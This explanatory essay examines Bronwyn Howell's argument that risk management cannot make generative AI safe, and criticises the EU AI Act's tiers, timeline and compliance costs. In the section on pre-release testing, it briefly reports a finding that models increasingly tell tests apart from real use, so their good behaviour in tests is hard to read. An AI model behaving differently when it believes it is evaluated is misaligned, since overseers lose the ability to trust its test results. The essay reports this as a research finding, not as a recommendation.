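# Bronwyn Howell on AI risk management and the EU AI Act

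## Who is Bronwyn Howell, and what rules is she writing about?

Bronwyn Howell is a New Zealand scholar of regulation who writes about artificial intelligence for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a center-right think tank in Washington. The law she criticizes most is the European Union's AI Act. The Act relies on risk management, the practice of identifying possible harms, estimating their likelihood and severity, and reducing them to an accepted level. Howell argues that nobody has the knowledge to do this for generative AI (pretrained models that produce text, images, code or other content).

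Her main post is at Victoria University of Wellington. According to her staff profile there, *Bronwyn Howell*, she has been a senior lecturer in the School of Management since 2019 and teaches decision-making and operations management. She worked in information technology and health, ran the New Zealand Institute for the Study of Competition and Regulation from 2009 to 2014, and completed her doctorate in 2016. She researches the governance of new technology projects, mostly mobile networks, blockchain and now AI, and is an associate editor of the journal *Telecommunications Policy*. Her background is in regulation and decision theory rather than computer science.

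She is also a senior research associate at the University of Florida's Public Utility Research Center. Her title at AEI is less clear. The introduction to Pethokoukis and Howell's *Regulating AI* (2024), a podcast interview by her AEI colleague James Pethokoukis, has her as a nonresident senior fellow, while the university profile still had "Adjunct Scholar" in mid-2026. She certainly remains active there, with a post roughly every fortnight. Her main texts on AI are these:

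- April 2021: *Big Data and Algorithmic Intelligence: Should Policymakers Be Worried?*, an AEI post from the years before ChatGPT.
- Spring 2024: *Can AI Regulation Really Make Us Safe(r)?*, a post comparing AI rules with the nineteenth-century laws that put a man with a red flag in front of every motor car.
- May 2024: *Regulating AI*, the interview with Pethokoukis, in which she goes through most of her argument in plain speech.
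- September 2024: *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI*, a report on why frameworks designed for older "big data" AI fit generative models badly.
- October 2024: *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, the report that sets out her case most fully and adds insurance to her proposals.
- February 2025: *WEIRD? Institutions and Consumers' Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence in 31 Countries*. The summary in AEI's *Research Archive* gives the main finding of the 2023 survey behind it: people in developed Western economies took a markedly dimmer view of AI than people elsewhere.
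- September 2026: *Should Governments Regulate an AI Model Development Slowdown?*, a post telling AI leaders to look for solutions among themselves before turning to politicians.
- December 2026: *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, a post arguing that managing risks in the industries that use AI matters as much as managing those of the most advanced models.

### Risk, uncertainty and precaution

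Howell's case depends on a distinction that the American economist Frank Knight drew in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). Risk, in Knight's sense, means that people know the possible outcomes and can give them probabilities. When someone throws a fair die, for example, each of the six faces has a one-in-six chance of coming up. Someone who loses $600 whenever a six appears will lose $100 a throw on average, so an insurer could cover the loss for a little more than that and stay in business.

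Uncertainty means that nobody can know the outcomes, or their probabilities, in advance. The usual example is the social effects of a new technology. Someone who saw the first motor cars could have predicted collisions, but could hardly have predicted the postwar suburb or the damage that leaded petrol did to children. They also had no record of earlier cars to help them estimate the odds of either.

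The definition covers two situations. In the first, people can name the possible bad outcomes but don't know their probabilities, so they can still prepare for the worst one. In the second, which matters more for Howell's argument, they cannot list the outcomes. AEI's *Who Will Monitor the AI Monitors and What Should They Watch* applies Knight's distinction to AI in this way, arguing that the technology may produce complete surprises that even prudent risk management could not anticipate, because developers are still learning what their systems can do.

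Not all economists accept the distinction between risk and uncertainty. Milton Friedman rejected it, arguing that we can treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event. On that view, a regulator can always make at least a rough estimate, and risk and uncertainty differ only in how good the estimate is.

The precautionary principle is the rule that authorities should restrict an innovation with unknown effects until there is enough assurance that it is safe. In the interview with Pethokoukis, Howell describes two forms of it. In the first, the innovation stays off the market until someone can guarantee that it does no harm. In the second, it is released under tight conditions after tests have shown that any harm stays below a set level. New medicines are treated the second way. The 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment contains a weaker version, under which a lack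 of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. How precautionary an AI law looks therefore depends partly on which version the reader has in mind.

An ex ante rule is a duty that someone must meet before harm occurs, such as crash-testing a new car or documenting a product before release. Ex post redress is compensation or correction after harm has occurred, through liability law, insurance or a public scheme. A lawsuit over faulty brakes is one example. Precaution always works through ex ante rules, but many ex ante rules, such as fire codes, deal with dangers that engineers understand very well rather than unknown ones. Howell would shift much of the emphasis in AI policy from ex ante rules to ex post redress.

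### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the Act in 2021, and the EU published the final text in its Official Journal on 12 July 2024. Howell's interview with Pethokoukis took place while the law was still going through the EU's legislative process, and her two long reports came out within months of the Act's publication.

Article 3 of the Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. This is roughly risk in Knight's sense, since it assumes that someone can estimate the probability. The Act gives no formula for combining the two and no scale for measuring either.

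On this basis the Act sorts AI systems into four tiers, which the European Commission's *AI Act* page describes with examples. The top tier covers nine practices that the Act bans outright, including social scoring, harmful manipulation, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases. The second tier is high-risk systems, which most of the Act's text concerns. The third is limited-risk systems, whose providers and users mainly have to be transparent with the public. For example, a chatbot's provider must make sure that people know they are dealing with a machine. All other systems, such as spam filters, carry minimal risk and almost no duties.

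A system can become high-risk in two ways. One runs through product safety law and catches AI that serves as a safety component of a regulated product, or is such a product itself, as in robot-assisted surgery. The other runs through a list of uses in Annex III, which covers eight areas:

- biometrics, such as remote identification and emotion recognition
- critical infrastructure
- education, including the scoring of exams
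- employment and the management of workers, including software that sorts job applications
- access to essential services, such as credit and public benefits
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- courts and democratic processes

Systems on the list are exempt if they pose no significant risk, for example because they perform only a narrow procedural task. In general, a system's purpose determines its tier. The same language model may be subject to almost no duties when a shop uses it to draft product descriptions, but to many when an employer uses it to rank candidates. Howell objects to this method of classification.

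Providers of high-risk systems must keep technical documentation, govern their training data, provide for human oversight and meet standards of accuracy and robustness. Article 9, the most relevant provision here, also requires them to run a risk management system for the whole life of the product. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system as intended. It must then estimate those risks under both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. Once the system is on the market, the provider must also evaluate any further risks that appear in monitoring data. Finally, it must take measures against the risks and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

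The Act leaves much of this to the provider's judgement. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), another Washington think tank, describes the requirements as deliberately open-ended. For instance, the Act requires that people can effectively oversee a system, but doesn't further specify what effective oversight is. The words "reasonably foreseeable" also exclude harms that no one could have foreseen from the first two steps of Article 9. Such harms can enter the process only through monitoring, after the system is in use.

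General-purpose AI models have their own chapter, which the Council and the European Parliament added to the Commission's proposal. Under the Act, such a model is one able to perform many different tasks, and its rules are separate from those for the systems that other firms build on it. Every provider must document the model, give information to the firms that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. (Open-source models escape some of these duties.)

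Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning, roughly, risk that stems from the most advanced capabilities and could spread widely through the economy or society. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. The provider may contest the presumption, and the Commission may also designate models below the threshold. Providers of these models must test them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and tampering. The threshold is a proxy for danger that developers can measure before release, when no one has yet seen what the model does in the world. The legal scholar Samuel Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the Act's concept of systemic risk turns uncertainty about these models into a flexible legal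 category without resolving it.

### What applies in December 2026

In July 2026 the EU changed the Act's timetable through an amending regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law firm Garrigues, in *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*, notes that the amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules were due to start. For the uses in Annex III, it moved the start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

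Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. A company that follows an official harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply with the Act, so the standards would turn phrases like "effective oversight" into requirements an engineer can check. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026, gives a timeline of the work. The Commission asked the European standards bodies for the standards in May 2023. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management. The Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models and instead pointed providers to a code of practice.

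The dates now run as follows.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models; rules on governance and most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including most transparency duties; enforcement begins, with fines for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | The ninth ban, on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; the duty to mark AI-generated content, for certain systems already on the market before August 2026 |
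| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |

The Act's bans and its duties for general-purpose models are in force, but the Article 9 duty to run a risk management system does not yet bind anyone, so Howell's criticism of that duty is a prediction about how it will work.

### The two American documents

Howell also writes about two US texts from 2023. The first, published in January, is the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. It groups the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. An organisation assigns responsibility for AI risks, works out the context and possible harms, measures them, and then decides what to do about them. The framework's definition of risk closely resembles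 the EU's, combining the probability of an event with the size of its consequences. The framework is voluntary and carries no penalties.

The second is the executive order on AI that President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. It required developers of the most powerful models to report their training runs and safety test results to the government, and directed agencies, including NIST, to write guidelines and standards. Howell told Pethokoukis in May 2024 that most of the order concerned protocols and processes nobody had yet worked out.

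The AEI post on red flag laws describes both the EU and the US as having a "precautionary risk management approach". That is a fair enough description of their methods, but the two always differed greatly in legal force. The Act allows fines of up to 7% of a company's worldwide turnover for the banned practices, while the American approach consisted largely of voluntary guidance and instructions to agencies.

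The gap has since widened. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and three days later signed his own, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". The think tank ORF Middle East reports that the NIST framework was also revoked, but this seems to be wrong. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration told NIST to revise the framework by removing its references to misinformation, diversity and climate change.

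## Why does she say risk management cannot make generative AI safe?

In the published summary of her October 2024 report, Howell argues in four steps:

1. Risk management presumes that people know the possible outcomes in advance.
2. Nobody knows them for generative AI. The models adapt continuously and can produce an endless variety of outputs, and people use them inside complex social systems that nobody fully understands either.
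3. Rules based on risk management therefore cannot prevent harms that nobody could have known about.
4. Some harm is inevitable while society learns, so generative AI needs a different framework, one that manages the consequences of harm without discouraging innovation.

### What risk management needs

AEI's *Harm, Safety, Effective AI Risk Management, and Regulation* (2024), a post from three months earlier, explains the requirements in more detail. To manage a harm, people must be able to define it, which requires a theory of how it arises, and they must be able to detect it. They must also design an instrument that prevents the harm or reduces its effects. The instrument has to work, give few false alarms, miss few real cases and cost less than the harm it is expected to avert. House fires easily meet these requirements because people know how fires start and a smoke alarm costs a few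 dollars.

The post argues that large language models do not meet the definition. Their developers build them for other people to use and modify in countless applications, and cannot explain why a model produces a particular output. At best, developers can manage the harms they have already seen, such as biased answers or mistakes in specific tasks.

This argument has a gap, because a developer who cannot explain a model's errors can still count them. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone worked out how it acts. Suppose a tester puts 3,000 questions to a chatbot and gets no dangerous answers. A standard rule of thumb for such cases is to divide three by the number of trials, so she can be 95% confident that the true rate of dangerous answers is below one in 1,000. She has measured risk in Knight's sense without understanding the model.

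Even at a rate just under one in 1,000, a chatbot that answers a million questions a day would give almost 1,000 dangerous answers daily. Her estimate also applies only to questions like the ones she asked. It would be of little use if the public started asking about other things, or if a firm connected the chatbot to its payment system. Howell's argument is much stronger here, because nobody can draw a fair sample of uses that don't exist yet.

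Howell also thinks the lawmakers never considered the problem. In *Who Will Monitor the AI Monitors?* (Howell, April 2024), she counted 767 instances of "risk" in the EU text and 101 in President Biden's executive order. The order never mentioned uncertainty, and the EU text mentioned only legal uncertainty. But a word count can mislead, because ISO 31000, the international standard on risk management, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". According to AEI, both the Act and the NIST framework follow that standard's processes. Risk managers also use the word "risk" more loosely than Knight did, and can write "we don't know how customers will use this" in a risk register without assigning it a probability.

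### Older AI and generative AI

Howell thinks risk management is probably satisfactory for "good, old-fashioned" symbolic AI, meaning programs that follow rules written by people. When tax software gets a deduction wrong, for example, a programmer can find the faulty rule and correct it, which makes the program a little more precise. Generative models instead learn patterns from vast amounts of text or images, and people value them for their variety. Someone who asks for a poem twice expects two different poems. Howell argues that a process aimed at constraint and precision therefore works against the purpose of generative models.

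AEI's *Regulating Complex and Uncertain AI Technologies* (2025) makes the same contrast but describes old-fashioned AI as "big data tools", which are different from symbolic AI. A bank's credit-scoring model, for example, learns from the records of past borrowers instead of following rules someone wrote, and it can be quite opaque. Many of the uses in the Act's Annex III, such as scoring borrowers or sorting job applications, usually rely on such models, which are neither symbolic nor generative.

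*Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) draws a better distinction. It argues that policymakers developed many of their tools for predictive AI, which scores or classifies, and that some of the assumptions behind those tools fail for generative AI. One reason is that generative AI is too general and adaptable to be a good target for regulation. This supports Howell's diagnosis, but the paper recommends different policy responses for generative AI, which need not mean fewer rules before release.

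Howell's second step also concerns people. HealthExec's *4 points crucial to the nimble regulation of GenAI* quotes a passage from the report in which she writes that generative AI combines complex AI systems with complex human systems, and that both have unpredictable outcomes. She told Pethokoukis that the deep uncertainty lies where the systems intersect rather than in the engineering.

If so, older AI has the same problem. The Dutch tax authority used a fairly ordinary risk-scoring model, simpler than a chatbot, to pick out childcare benefit claims for checking. The model helped to ruin thousands of innocent families, though much of the damage came from harsh rules and officials who assumed fraud. The difference between old and new AI is therefore one of degree. Howell could fairly answer that the difference is still large, because a benefits model has only one job and people can use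 a language model for any job they think of.

### Medicines and open models

In her interview with Pethokoukis, Howell also explains why testing works for medicines. She says it is fairly obvious that the people a new medicine might harm are those who take it. Chemists and doctors know enough about the medicine to judge in advance which doses are clearly unsafe, marginal or safe. The manufacturer also has contracts with the firms that handle the medicine, so it can control the conditions under which it reaches the market. AI developers, by contrast, don't know everything their models can do, so they don't know which harms to test for.

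Medicines don't always fit this description. Thalidomide, a sedative that went on sale in West Germany in 1957, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children whose mothers had taken it during pregnancy. It was not obvious whom the drug would harm, and the victims were not the people who took it. Regulators responded by requiring more tests before approval and monitoring medicines more closely afterwards. They didn't conclude that testing was the wrong approach, even though it will never catch every harm.

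Howell argues more convincingly that developers lose control of open models after release. A developer can test a model and publish a system card, a document that reports the tests and the model's limits. But if the model is open, anyone can download it, alter it and build it into another product. The system card then no longer describes the model that some users are running. The developer has no contract with most of the people who download the model, usually doesn't know who they are, and can't recall their copies.

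Developers have much more control over how a model is used after release if they run it on their own servers. OpenAI can change or withdraw a hosted model for every user overnight, whereas a drug company cannot do this with pills people already have at home. A regulator could treat hosted models differently from models that others can run themselves.

Howell's colleague Daniel Lyons has since used her argument against a proposal that the Trump administration was reportedly considering in May 2026. Under it, the government would approve new AI models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves drugs. In *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, Lyons (2026) argues that a drug has fixed chemical properties and bounded risks, while a language model has a nearly infinite range of inputs and uses. He asks how a government program could certify a model as safe if developers cannot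 eliminate hallucination, the tendency of models to state falsehoods as fact.

Nobody has managed to eliminate hallucination, but it is a poor example of Knightian uncertainty. The problem is well known, and researchers can estimate how often it happens on a given set of questions. A hospital can take that estimate into account and have a doctor check the answers.

### The man with the red flag

Howell's main historical example is the law that made someone with a red flag walk ahead of early cars. AEI quotes the original, Britain's Locomotives Act of 1865. The person had to stay at least sixty yards in front of the vehicle, warn the riders and drivers of horses, signal when the vehicle should stop, and help horses get past. This limited the vehicle to walking pace. Parliament repealed the rule in 1896. Vermont passed a similar law in 1894 and repealed it two years later.

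Howell argues that the regulators who kept cars slow were thinking of runaway horses. A carriage at speed could get away from its driver and hurt bystanders. But an engine has no will of its own, and a trained driver had more control over a car than a coachman had over his horses. The regulators had replaced an unfamiliar problem with a familiar one that they knew how to solve. AEI's 2025 post links this to what the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick called attribute substitution, in which people faced with a hard question answer an easier one without noticing. According to the post, EU policymakers made the same mistake with broadband when they treated new networks like the old telephone monopolies, which deterred investment in rival networks.

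In Howell's account, the rule failed to address the danger of fast cars on busy streets because nobody could see a fast car while it was in force. It gave pedestrians a false sense of security, since they learned to watch for the flag rather than the car and were unprepared for the speed of cars once the flag was gone. Howell adds that nobody at the time was thinking about carbon emissions, which she calls the existential risk of motor vehicles.

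The wording of the 1865 Act doesn't quite fit the story. The person with the flag had to warn people on horseback and help their horses past. This suggests that lawmakers worried locomotives would frighten horses, which was a real danger when the roads were full of them. The lawmakers were also thinking of heavy steam engines, since the petrol car was still about twenty years away. The timing helps Howell's wider case, because a rule for one technology ended up governing another.

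The claim about false security has less support. AEI's 2025 post says that many more people were harmed because the laws discouraged them from learning, but it gives no casualty figures. Britain had very few cars in 1896, so few pedestrians could have picked up bad habits from watching them. Cars also killed large numbers of pedestrians in American states that never had a flag law. The simpler explanation for the deaths is that fast cars suddenly became common.

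The general worry could still be right for AI. A patient who sees an official mark of approval on a medical chatbot may check its advice less carefully. Howell says only that regulation may have this effect. Researchers could test it with an experiment.

Lindsey (2026), a law review article on AI rules, also treats the Red Flag Acts as regulation that caused unintended harm. But it looks for lessons in the Meat Inspection Act too, the 1906 law that put federal inspectors into American slaughterhouses. Those inspectors knew roughly what bad meat looked like. Anyone who uses either law as a precedent for AI is therefore assuming something about how well people understand AI's dangers.

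### Does the conclusion follow?

Foresight cannot prevent harms that nobody can foresee. This is nearly true by definition, and a supporter of the EU Act can accept it. It is only nearly true because some precautions work without foresight. Hansson points out in *Safe Design* (2006) that engineers use safety strategies partly to cope with hazards whose probabilities they cannot meaningfully estimate. A ship's designer divides the hull into watertight compartments without knowing whether ice, a rock or another ship will make the hole. Similarly, an AI developer without a complete list of what might go wrong can release a model to a few users first, or require a person's approval before it spends money.

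Howell's argument that unforeseeable harms call for a different framework needs another premise. Either the unforeseeable harms must matter more than the foreseeable ones, or managing the foreseeable ones must cost more than it is worth. Her complaint to Pethokoukis about the "huge overhead" of reporting suggests the second, but supporting it would take figures for both the costs and the harm avoided.

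Her own report also accepts that risk management reduces some harm. In a passage that HealthExec quotes, she predicts that firms following the American guidelines will provide "greater assurances and harm reduction" than those following the EU rules, at a higher cost of compliance.

How much people can foresee also depends on how specifically they describe the harm. In 2022 nobody could have listed every fraud that criminals would commit with chatbots, but it was easy to expect fraud. Similarly, a city can put up traffic lights without knowing who would otherwise have been run over. Howell objects that regulators are watching for bias, political contamination and deepfakes because they met these problems in earlier technology. But familiar harms still matter, and generative models can produce better deepfakes than earlier technology could.

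Howell might reply that the familiar harms are the small ones, and that the list will miss whatever turns out to be the leaded petrol of AI. This could well be true, but it doesn't obviously favor lighter rules, because being unable to rule out a catastrophe is also a reason to hold a model back. Howell says in the interview that uncertainty is "a two-sided thing", meaning that caution can deprive society of great benefits. Releasing a model can also do harm. AEI's July 2024 post accepts this and advises decision-makers to compare the worst case of releasing a technology with the worst case of withholding it, including the benefits lost, and to intervene when "waiting and learning" is no longer prudent. The post doesn't explain how to recognize that moment, and for a fast-moving danger it might come before there is much to learn from.

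Samuel Carey's article on the EU Act challenges Howell's view that the Act overlooks uncertainty. If Carey is right that systemic risk is a flexible legal category, officials may be able to apply the existing duties to a newly discovered danger without waiting for a new law, so the Act is less tied to past harms than Howell suggests. But that flexibility would also give companies another reason to complain about the Act, because developers could not be sure in advance what the duties cover.

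### Testing before release

AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks, are one response to the problem that nobody knows what the models can do. Britain announced the first at the AI summit it hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The European Policy Centre's *The Paris Summit* recounts that at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU pledged to set up institutes and a network to connect them. China attended but did not join the pledge. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from another Washington think tank, lists the network's initial members as the United States, the United Kingdom, the EU, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France, Kenya and Australia. Their experts planned to meet for the first time in San Francisco that November.

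The British and American governments then dropped the word "safety" from the names of their AI institutes. The UK body became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, the week of the Paris summit. In *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), the Center for AI Policy feared that this change might narrow the institute's focus. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation a few months later. The AI Security Institute still tests leading systems before their public release.

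Howell seems to have written nothing on the institutes or the summits, but some of her comments are relevant to them. In *Competition in AI Regulation*, Howell (2024) mentions the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative on voluntary rules for advanced AI, as one of several schemes that can usefully compete, and says the worst outcome would be rapid convergence on a single global set of standards. A few days earlier, in *AI Regulation Increases Certainty*, Howell (2024) accepted that cooperation between governments could make it cheaper to launch products in many countries. But she also called the state as blind as the developers, if not more so, and warned that a government "safe space" for new technology is only a model of the world, limited by what its designers know. By the same reasoning, the institutes' tests could only look for what the testers had thought of.

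Howell is more positive in the October 2024 report, where, according to HealthExec, she sees a possible benefit in having developers open their models and training data to independent third parties for evaluation. The institutes do some of this evaluation, so she may object to them less than to the EU.

The International AI Safety Report, which the Bletchley summit commissioned and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, supports some of her doubts. Its 2026 edition describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in real use. It also warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes their good behavior in tests harder to interpret. Gasser (2026) adds in *AI's Measurement Trap* that researchers do so little evaluation after release that there is hardly any evidence on whether the earlier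 checks still hold.

All of these people still support testing. Gasser wants continuous scrutiny of the measurements themselves. In *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*, MacCarthy welcomes the end of the "safety" summits but argues that governments still need testing institutions to keep companies working on real, foreseeable risks.

### Measuring a capability and predicting a harm

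Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 illustrates the evaluation gap. In a statement quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026), the company said the model could outdo "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic discovered this through its own testing, so it withheld the model from the public and instead gave access to a small group of companies, including Amazon and Google, to help them strengthen their defenses.

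Anthropic measured a capability. To predict the harm, it would also have needed to know who would get hold of the model, which systems they would attack and how quickly other people would repair the flaws. It could not have learned any of this by testing the model. It was still reasonable for Anthropic to act. By the checklist in AEI's July 2024 post, it could define a harm (criminals breaking into computers), detect the ability behind it and design an instrument (restricted access). It is much harder to say whether the benefits of restricting access outweighed the drawbacks, because that depends on attacks that never took place.

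Lyons takes the case as proof that companies can police themselves without a government mandate. The case is also in tension with the argument he takes from Howell, that meaningful risk assessment of AI models is difficult, because Anthropic had just made one. The two are consistent only if testing can find a particular danger without certifying that a model is safe, and this does seem to be the case. One successful break-in proves that a model can hack, but a thousand failed attempts do not prove that it can't. Tests therefore can't support a drug-style certificate of safety, though companies could meet a duty to run hacking tests before release and tell the government the results.

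## What does she object to in the EU AI Act?

In her May 2024 interview with Pethokoukis, Howell raised four main objections to the Act. She said that it focuses on harms known from earlier technology, that its annex is based on protecting chosen parts of society rather than on what a system does, that its reporting is costly, and that only rich firms can afford to comply.

She also mistakenly told Pethokoukis that the parliament had not yet signed the law. The European Parliament had settled the wording when it approved the law two months earlier, on 13 March 2024, by 523 votes to 46. She may have been thinking of the formal signature, which followed in June, or of the Council's final vote, which came four days after AEI published the interview.

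### Harms known from earlier technology

The Act's history partly supports Howell's complaint about old harms. The Commission proposed the law nineteen months before ChatGPT appeared, when people were arguing about software for hiring, lending and policing, and all three are in Annex III.

Article 9's testing rules also support her objection. Providers must test high-risk systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". A company that sells exam-marking software can decide in advance that its marks may differ from a human marker's by more than one grade on at most 2% of papers, but it can't set a threshold for a kind of failure that nobody has thought of.

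But the *EU AI Act* (2024) does more than look backward, because the provider's duties continue after release. It defines post-market monitoring as collecting and reviewing experience from a system's use, so that the provider can correct problems immediately. Providers of high-risk systems must also report serious incidents, normally within 15 days and sooner if someone has died. Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The definition depends on the result, not the cause, so if a hospital's triage software contributes to a patient's death in a way no engineer had imagined, the provider still has to report it.

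The monitoring has gaps, though. These duties cover high-risk systems, and a separate set covers the most advanced general-purpose models. A harm that builds up slowly, as the damage from leaded petrol did, may never be recognised as an incident. The Commission can add uses to Annex III without new legislation, but only within the eight existing areas and if the new use is at least as risky as those already listed. New harms are therefore judged against old ones, which is close to Howell's complaint.

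For anything further, the EU has to change the law, as it did in 2026 when it banned AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that such systems had come into widespread use since the Act's adoption. Lawmakers already knew about deepfakes in 2024, but mostly required people to label them. Howell could cite the two-year delay as a failure of foresight, but she has also written that regulation should address real harms, as this ban did.

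### Sectors, uses and the annex

Howell told Pethokoukis that the annex has more to do with which sectors of society the EU doesn't want harmed than with the risk of the AI itself. In her view, the EU is putting users behind guardrails. She suggested that it might then make more sense to restrict who may use AI than who may produce it.

She is right that nobody has to measure how dangerous a particular system is before it falls under the annex. But its entries are narrower than whole sectors. Under employment, for example, the annex covers software that sorts job applications but not an ordinary payroll program. The annex also mostly protects people other than the users. An employer uses the sorting software, and the applicant may not know it exists, so forbidding applicants to use AI would not protect them.

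The complaint also fits badly with her preference for use-specific rules, since the annex is a list of uses. The two are compatible if her real objection is to uniformity. The Act applies broadly the same duties to exam marking and border control, places most of them on the provider, and adds them to existing sector law. A banking supervisor writing rules for credit scoring would know more about lending and could put the duties on the bank. This objection is reasonable, but it concerns who writes the rules and how much they vary, not whether to regulate by use. Howell didn't draw that distinction in the interview.

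Martin Ebers, a law professor at the University of Tartu in Estonia, makes a more careful case against the annex. He thinks risk-based regulation is the right approach to AI but the Act departs from it. In his account, lawmakers chose the categories through political bargaining, with little evidence of actual harm. A provider whose product has a listed use must document why it should be exempt.

Ebers also objects that the Act has no separate step for weighing benefits against risks. Suppose an opaque diagnostic model finds more tumors than one that doctors can interpret. EU law on medical devices allows the manufacturer to argue that the benefit outweighs the opacity, but he finds it unclear whether the AI Act does. He also thinks the Act's definition of AI is too broad, because it can put predictable, rule-following software, which he thinks needs risk management least, under the same duties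 as machine learning. Howell, by contrast, thinks risk management works best for predictable software.

Howell and Ebers differ most on the remedy. Ebers believes the Commission can fix much of the Act through guidelines, technical standards and its powers to amend the lists. Howell thinks better implementation cannot make up for the fact that nobody has the necessary knowledge.

Defenders of the Act reasonably answer that a closed list gives a company a fair idea from the start of whether the strict rules apply, while a case-by-case test could require a legal opinion for every product. Digital rights groups such as EDRi, which campaigned against the 2026 changes, also see the Act as protection for people who have little power over the systems that judge them. In their view, a faster court system would not make up for unfair trials. Ebers agrees that rights are not a matter of degree, but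 concludes that a risk-based law is poorly suited to protecting them.

The Act's list of high-risk uses is easier to defend as a political decision about which uses deserve scrutiny than as a measurement of risk. Parliaments routinely make such decisions, but supporters who defend the list that way can't claim much scientific authority for it.

### Large models and large firms

Howell says that the EU assigns risk according to how much money a developer has, and that a model's size affects which rules apply in the "high-risk, most regulated area". Her account conflates two parts of the Act. A system is high-risk because of its use, whatever the size of the model. Even a small model that a student trains on a laptop is high-risk if an employer buys it to rank job applicants.

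Computing power matters only in the separate rules for general-purpose models, where exceeding a threshold triggers extra duties on systemic risk. The threshold does not measure a firm's wealth, but few poor firms will reach it because a training run that large costs tens of millions of dollars. Ebers also criticizes the threshold, because some smaller models are as capable as larger ones. He adds that France and Germany lobbied to keep their own start-ups, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, below it. If so, this part of the Act was designed to spare smaller firms.

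Howell also wondered whether the EU was creating a "de facto insurance fund". Her idea was that if only wealthy firms can afford to develop AI, someone will be able to pay when things go wrong. She offered this as speculation, and the Act contains little to support it. It doesn't require AI developers to hold minimum capital or buy insurance, and its fines don't go to victims.

More broadly, she worries that the rules will shut out the students and hobbyists who, she says, produce much of the innovation by experimenting with open-source models. But much of this work falls outside the Act, which does not apply to research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. The Act also exempts free and open-source systems unless they are high-risk, are banned or have transparency duties. The students' problems would start when they tried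 to sell their system to a school or an employer.

### What compliance costs

Howell called the reporting a "massive overhead" but gave no figure. The best-known estimate comes from a 2021 study for the Commission led by CEPS, a Brussels think tank. For a high-risk system that costs €170,000 to develop, the study estimated annual compliance costs of €29,277, made up as follows.

| Requirement | Estimated yearly cost |
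|---|---|
| Accuracy and robustness | €10,733 |
| Human oversight | €7,764 |
| Documents and record-keeping | €4,390 |
| Information for users | €3,627 |
| Training data | €2,763 |

Paperwork in the narrow sense (records and information for users) costs about €8,000, just over a quarter of the total. Most of the rest pays for checking that the system works and having a person oversee it. That spending is harder to dismiss as "wasted overhead", as Howell does.

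In *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, Mills (2026) gives a similar, more recent range of €23,850 to €40,400 per system and attributes the figures to the Commission.

The larger expense may be the quality management system that every provider of high-risk AI needs. The CEPS study estimated that setting one up from scratch would cost a firm €193,000 to €330,000, and running it about €71,000 a year. Many manufacturers of medical devices and machinery already have one, but a software start-up probably doesn't. For a start-up with revenue of €500,000 a year, setting up the system could take around half of that, and the yearly duties for a single product another 6%. Both expenses would be negligible for a company with revenue of €5 billion. Howell is therefore right that the burden favors large firms, though this is because of fixed costs rather than model size.

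The Act offers smaller firms lower caps on fines, simpler documentation and priority access to regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised programs for testing new systems. These measures reduce the imbalance but do not remove it.

All of these figures are forecasts. The CEPS study came out before lawmakers had agreed on the final text, and the high-risk rules still don't apply. A company that already tests its products and keeps records would pay less than the full amount. The estimates cover only costs, so they can't show whether the rules are worth having.

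### What the EU has changed since

The Commission published the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models, and its third chapter, on safety and security, is for providers of models with systemic risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

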